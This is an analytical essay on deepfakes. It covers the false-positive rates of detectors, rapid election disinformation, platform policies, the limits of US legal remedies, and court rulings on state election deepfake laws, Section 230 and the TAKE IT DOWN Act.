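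| | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villasenor's 90%, with an assumed 1% false-positive rate | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| BitMind, limited to 1% false positives | 236 | 9,990 | 2% |
| BitMind at its normal setting | 582 | about 137,000 | 0.4% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the genuine videos in that test had all looked suspicious to somebody. But detectors also have trouble with ordinary recordings. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on more than 9,000 smartphone photographs. Several detectors flagged no more than 11% of the photographs when their thresholds were set on older fakes, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were set on modern AI images. These were still images, mostly from older phones, so the figures do not carry over directly to video.

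A flag is more likely to be correct when someone already has a reason to doubt the video. Among 1,000 disputed videos, half of them fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos would produce 450 correct flags and five wrong ones. Detection is therefore much better suited to a newsroom examining a doubtful clip than to a platform that removes videos automatically. In Scientific American, Farid compared a tool with too many false positives to car alarms, which people learn to ignore.

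### When there is no time to check

Villasenor's November 2020 Brookings paper covers a harder case, fast-moving falsehoods he called rapid disinformation attacks. In his hypothetical, supporters of a presidential candidate spend months building realistic social media accounts with AI-generated profile pictures and real followers. On the morning of Election Day, those accounts report that polling stations in the opponent's strongest precincts have closed. Some post photographs, and others reply that they were locked out too. Real users pass on the warning, and local broadcasters repeat it.

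Within half an hour, reporters reach the polling stations and find them open. But some voters hear only the first reports and stay at home. Others wait until the afternoon, when the queues are so long that some people leave. In Villasenor's scenario, tens of thousands of votes are lost and the result of the election changes. He assumed those numbers, but the same events could happen even if nobody believed the rumour for more than a few hours.

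An automated system would struggle to stop a false rumour of a closure, mainly because of limited time and data rather than image quality. A company that waits several hours for confirmation acts too late, but acting within minutes may silence people reporting a real closure. The choice is harder because a rumour that began ten minutes ago provides very few examples to train software on, whereas a platform can teach software to recognise a false medical claim using thousands of posts labelled true or false.

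The labels may also be deliberately false. Villasenor treats replies as a kind of label. For example, a voter who has just cast a ballot writes that the station is open, and an account belonging to the attackers writes that it is closed. Software that counts replies could classify the rumour as true and flag the people correcting it as the ones running the disinformation campaign. To prevent this, he suggested giving more weight to credible sources such as local news stations, and having staff on call during major elections. That would help only once a reporter reached the polling station. A platform could shorten the delay by showing voters a notice from election officials, without first deciding which accounts were lying.

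The paper discloses that Microsoft supported the Brookings programme that published it and that Facebook gave Brookings general funding. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings. The disclosure is still relevant because the paper leaves many decisions to the companies' own policies and favourably describes a detection method that Microsoft researchers helped develop.

### Defining a malicious deepfake

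Even with a perfect detector, a platform would still have to decide which deepfakes to remove. In his June 2019 Brookings commentary, Villasenor imagined a bad pianist who posts a doctored video in which he plays well. The video is false and deceptive, but hardly a social media company's business. A ban on all deepfakes would cover harmless ones such as the museum's talking Dalí, and the company would have to explain why it treated deepfakes differently from other false content. A ban on "malicious" deepfakes would require a definition of the word, and the target of an obvious parody might demand its removal. If the ban covered only deepfakes related to elections, the company would have to decide which ones those were.

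Facebook's owner, now called Meta, avoided the word in January 2020. It banned AI-made videos that would mislead an average viewer into thinking someone said words they never said, with an exception for parody and satire. That rule allowed the pianist, the parody and probably the Dalí. It also allowed the slowed-down Pelosi video, because nobody had used AI to make it. Villasenor was right that drawing the line is difficult, but the rule suggests that a company can draw a workable one if it accepts that the ban won't cover some damaging videos.

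In 2024 Meta announced that it would stop removing videos under that rule alone and rely more on labels, while still removing content that broke other rules, such as those against voter interference. That year YouTube began requiring uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made content, but a person trying to deceive voters has little reason to comply. Labels spare a company from deciding whether a video is malicious, but the company still has to find the video. A labeled video may also still influence viewers. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, many participants judged a man by a confession they had been warned was fake.

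## What the law can do without restricting protected speech

Platforms mostly choose for themselves which deepfakes to remove, but a court can order compensation for the harm a deepfake has done. In his February 2019 Brookings commentary, Villasenor listed six claims a victim might bring: defamation, false light, intentional infliction of emotional distress, the right of publicity, section 43(a) of the Lanham Act (the federal trademark statute) and copyright. He wrote that there was already "a substantive set of legal remedies" and that it was "far too early" to call them insufficient.

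He was more sceptical of new laws. He thought it very hard to draft a law specifically about deepfakes that neither repeated existing law nor conflicted with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment limits government restriction of speech, including much false and satirical speech. In the August 2019 Brookings podcast, he said he had seen no evidence that existing law had failed against deepfakes. That was true, but very few cases had tested it.

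### One fake video, six claims

Suppose that a week before an election, an anonymous account posts a realistic AI-generated video of a Senate candidate taking cash from a contractor she has never met. Her most obvious legal claim is defamation, for which she must prove that the video made a false statement of fact about her and harmed her reputation.

As a public figure, she must also prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. It means that the defendant knew the claim was false, or had serious doubts and published it anyway, whether or not he acted out of spite. The person who made the video knew the scene was invented, so the standard should not protect him, but it will protect most of the people who shared the video, because they believed it was real.

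| Claim | Who can sue | What they must broadly prove | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The candidate | A false factual claim, harm to reputation and actual malice | Against people who believed the video |
| False light | The candidate, in states that allow the claim | A highly offensive false impression, usually with actual malice | In states that reject the claim, and for the same reasons as defamation |
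| Emotional distress | The candidate | Outrageous conduct, severe distress and a false factual claim made with actual malice | Courts rarely find political attacks outrageous enough |
| Right of publicity | The candidate | Use of her name, image or voice without consent, usually for commercial gain | The video sells nothing |
| Lanham Act, section 43(a) | Someone with a commercial interest at stake | A misleading use in commerce, such as a false endorsement | The video sells nothing |
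| Copyright | The owner of the original footage | Copying of protected footage | A fully generated video may copy nothing, and fair use may excuse copying |

The list is therefore less useful to a candidate than its length suggests. The right of publicity and the Lanham Act are better suited to a fake of an actor endorsing a brand of vitamins.

The great advantage of copyright is speed. Under a 1998 federal statute, to keep its protection from copyright claims, a platform must promptly remove infringing material once the owner sends a valid notice, without waiting for a lawsuit. If the maker had altered footage that belonged to the candidate's campaign, she might get the video removed before the vote, but if he had generated it from a typed description, she would probably have no copyright to assert. Copyright will therefore apply to fewer fakes as fully generated video replaces face-swapping.

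The other claims usually take months or years. She may first need a court order to find out who posted the video. American judges are very reluctant to block speech before they have ruled it unlawful, because a mistaken order would silence someone who had done nothing wrong. Even if she wins damages, she may already have lost the election. Villasenor acknowledged that legal remedies generally come after the fact, and in his 2024 interview with USA Today he added that makers may be anonymous and the websites hosting their work may be abroad. The threat of damages is a reasonable deterrent to a campaign with a known address, but much less of one to a foreign intelligence service.

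She would also lose if viewers could tell that the video was a joke. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected an award for emotional distress over a crude parody of a television preacher, because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. In the podcast, Villasenor said that nobody should be forced to remove a parody just because its target dislikes it, as long as nobody uses it to deceive. But a realistic parody can become deceptive when someone else shares it without the label identifying it as a parody.

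### The Biden robocall

Villasenor's 2019 list did not include fraud or election law. Both, along with telephone regulation, are relevant to an audio deepfake from January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

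The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million that September for falsifying the caller ID, which made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The company that carried the calls paid $1 million in a settlement. The commission used a law that had nothing to do with AI, but that law would not have applied if Kramer had posted the same recording on social media.

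In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict may reflect the primary's odd status more than any weakness in the law.

The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued. Kramer did not defend the case, so a federal court entered a default judgment against him and ordered him to pay damages to the three voters. The case was a poor test of the law because nobody argued the other side.

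Authorities fined and prosecuted Kramer, the man responsible, under existing law, which supports Villasenor's claim that remedies were available. But the fine came eight months after the primary, and the verdict came 17 months after it. Kramer was also unusually easy to find, because the magician he had paid to make the recording told a reporter about it.

### Two early bills

Villasenor's example of a redundant bill was S.3805, introduced by a senator in December 2018 and soon expired. It would have made it a federal crime to create a deepfake with the intent of distributing it to facilitate a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation). The law professor Orin Kerr objected that "it's already a crime to commit a crime", and already a tort to commit a tort. Kerr accepted that the bill would add a federal criminal penalty. That could allow the prosecution of people who may otherwise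 escape it because a state prosecutor lacks the money or the reach to pursue them elsewhere, even if their conduct is already illegal.

His other example was a New York bill that would have restricted "digital replicas" of people and made a person's persona their property. The Walt Disney Company objected that it would interfere with telling stories about real people and events. The objection was sound despite Disney's obvious commercial interest, because a film about a governor has to portray the governor.

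Villasenor was right about the original bill, but New York dealt with much of the problem by passing a much narrower law in November 2020. It gave the heirs of performers and other well-known people control over commercial uses of the dead person's likeness for 40 years after death. It also restricted digital replicas of dead performers in scripted works unless they carried a clear disclaimer, and it exempted parody and news. A separate provision let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves.

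### Election deepfake laws in court

Several states have since tested his First Amendment warning. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted a video he had labelled a parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice said she was the "ultimate diversity hire", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). California's governor cited the video when he signed AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits against people who distributed "materially deceptive" election content.

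Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks and permanently blocked it in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means available. AB 2839 covered fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, even if they had harmed nobody, but not flattering ones. It also let anyone who received a covered fake sue.

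Mendez held that privacy torts, copyright and defamation "already provide recourse" to people whose reputations suffer. Villasenor had made a similar argument six years earlier. But California also wanted to protect voters, and paying the candidate damages later does not undo any effect on the election. For voters, Mendez pointed to fact-checking and public education. Those may help, but there is reason for doubt because fact-checks failed to repair politicians' reputations in experiments.

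The judge also suggested that California could limit the law to demonstrably false claims about things like the time and place of voting. Such a law would cover the closed polling stations in Villasenor's 2020 scenario, but not the envelope of cash.

A Hawaii court followed similar reasoning in January 2026. According to *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the state had conceded that much of what its law restricted was already defamation. The judge found that Hawaii had "failed to demonstrate that existing laws are insufficient". This finding closely matches Villasenor's argument. But the state had to prove its case and offered no evidence on this point, so the ruling does not establish that existing laws are sufficient.

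Minnesota's law has lasted longer, and no court has decided whether it is constitutional. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake without the subject's consent within 90 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to other periods and disqualified offenders from office. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label.

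A federal appeals court ruled against both Kohls and Franson in February 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) explains. The law covers only videos that a reasonable person would believe, so Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside it and he had no standing to sue. Franson had standing, but she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for. The court refused to suspend the law and did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment.

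The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page maintained by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the trial judge excluded an expert declaration submitted by the state because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented. The expert had said that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. The page also reports that the appeals court refused a rehearing and that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by X Corp., the owner of the social network X.

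### Bans and labels

A ban stops people from publishing a deepfake, while a disclosure rule lets them publish it with a label. The difference is less clear in practice. Hawaii's law allowed deceptive advertisements with a disclaimer, but on video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. California required a similar label even on parody. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), another page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Judge Mendez held that this requirement would "kill the joke".

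Montana lost an early ruling over its law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates and sent them out on flyers. Three of the candidates complained to the state. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer. The order does not protect anyone else, and the case continues.

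A rule requiring a short label on paid advertisements by campaigns and political committees would probably have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that political advertisements must state who paid for them. Requiring a speaker to say that an image is fake is a greater burden, but a modest label would still burden speech much less than Hawaii's did. The rule could cover much of the AI advertising of 2026, though not fakes posted by anonymous accounts.

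### Section 230 and the platforms

The candidate in the envelope video might prefer to sue the platform, which has money and is easier to find than the video's maker. Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, would usually block the suit because it shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, whether they leave a post up or take it down. It does not protect the person who made the video. The statute also has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, and courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception includes the right of publicity.

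California's second law, AB 2655, conflicted with this statute. It required platforms with at least a million users in the state to answer each report of a deceptive election deepfake within 36 hours, decide whether the content met the legal definition, and remove or label it if it did. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 cycle, according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

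Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice. X is right that a platform would have to use judgement to decide which posts met the definition. The challengers filed their answers in March 2026. The briefs do not concern AB 2839.

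AB 2655 also faces First Amendment objections. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), from two groups that oppose government control of online speech, argues that the law restricts even true speech about candidates. For example, a deepfake of a politician reading out a post he really wrote is a fake recording of a true statement.

In Minnesota, a judge threw out X's claim that Section 230 overrides the state's deepfake law but did not address the company's First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* that X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that gave it standing. The ruling is therefore little help in predicting what will happen to AB 2655.

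Villasenor warned in 2019 that weakening Section 230 because of deepfakes would cause "a whole cascade of unintended and damaging consequences", though he did not say what they were. Chesney and Citron, the law professors who coined the term "liar's dividend", instead proposed in their 2019 article on deepfakes that a platform should keep its Section 230 immunity only if it takes reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its service. They argued that victims often cannot find a deepfake's maker, and that a platform that can limit the damage has little legal reason to do so.

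Chesney and Citron are right about the gap, as the envelope video illustrates. But a platform would not know whether its efforts were "reasonable" until a court ruled on them, and removing a doubtful video would nearly always be safer than defending it. Because detectors are often wrong about genuine footage, platforms could remove a lot of lawful speech. A large company could bear the legal risk more easily than a small forum. A duty limited to content that is easier to identify and rarely has political value would avoid much of this problem.

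### Intimate deepfakes

Congress created a duty of that kind in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic deepfakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. For deepfakes of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and matters of public concern are exempt.

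The Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim does not have to identify the maker or go to court first, which addresses the problem of anonymous makers that Villasenor described in 2024. A foreign website may still ignore the request.

The criminal provisions took effect immediately, and an Ohio man who had used AI to make sexual images of people he knew was among the first convicted under them. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement, which is still too new to evaluate.

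Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people could use the removal process against lawful images. Copyright law lets a user contest a removal and penalises knowingly false notices, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does neither. The Act can penalise a platform for wrongly leaving an image up, but protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, so many will probably remove an image before establishing whether it is lawful. Villasenor warned about this sort of collateral damage in his 2024 interview, although the harm to lawful speech should be smaller than under a similar rule for political videos.

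The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes a federal right to sue the people who make or distribute them. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but it expired in the House. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House.

Laws on intimate images are probably easier to defend in court than laws on election deepfakes, as a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said of Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification". The ban targets the companies that provide the tools, and one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, sued days before it took effect in August 2026. A judge has twice refused to suspend the law. In the second ruling, the judge counted the company's delay against it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), so the law's survival so far is not strong evidence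 that it is constitutional.

By 2025, existing remedies had failed victims of deepfake intimate images, at least where the maker was anonymous. Many state laws against sharing intimate images predated deepfakes and covered only genuine images. A victim who had taken the original photograph could send a copyright notice, but a victim of a generated image usually could not. None of the other claims on Villasenor's list could get an image removed within days, and Section 230 protected the platform that hosted it. The content of the Take It Down Act suggests that Congress was responding to these failures. The vote alone does not show this, since Villasenor had observed in 2019 that legislators were under pressure to "do something" about deepfakes. A candidate with a week to go before an election faces the same lack of a fast remedy, but a 48-hour removal rule for political videos would also let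 candidates demand the removal of genuine ones.
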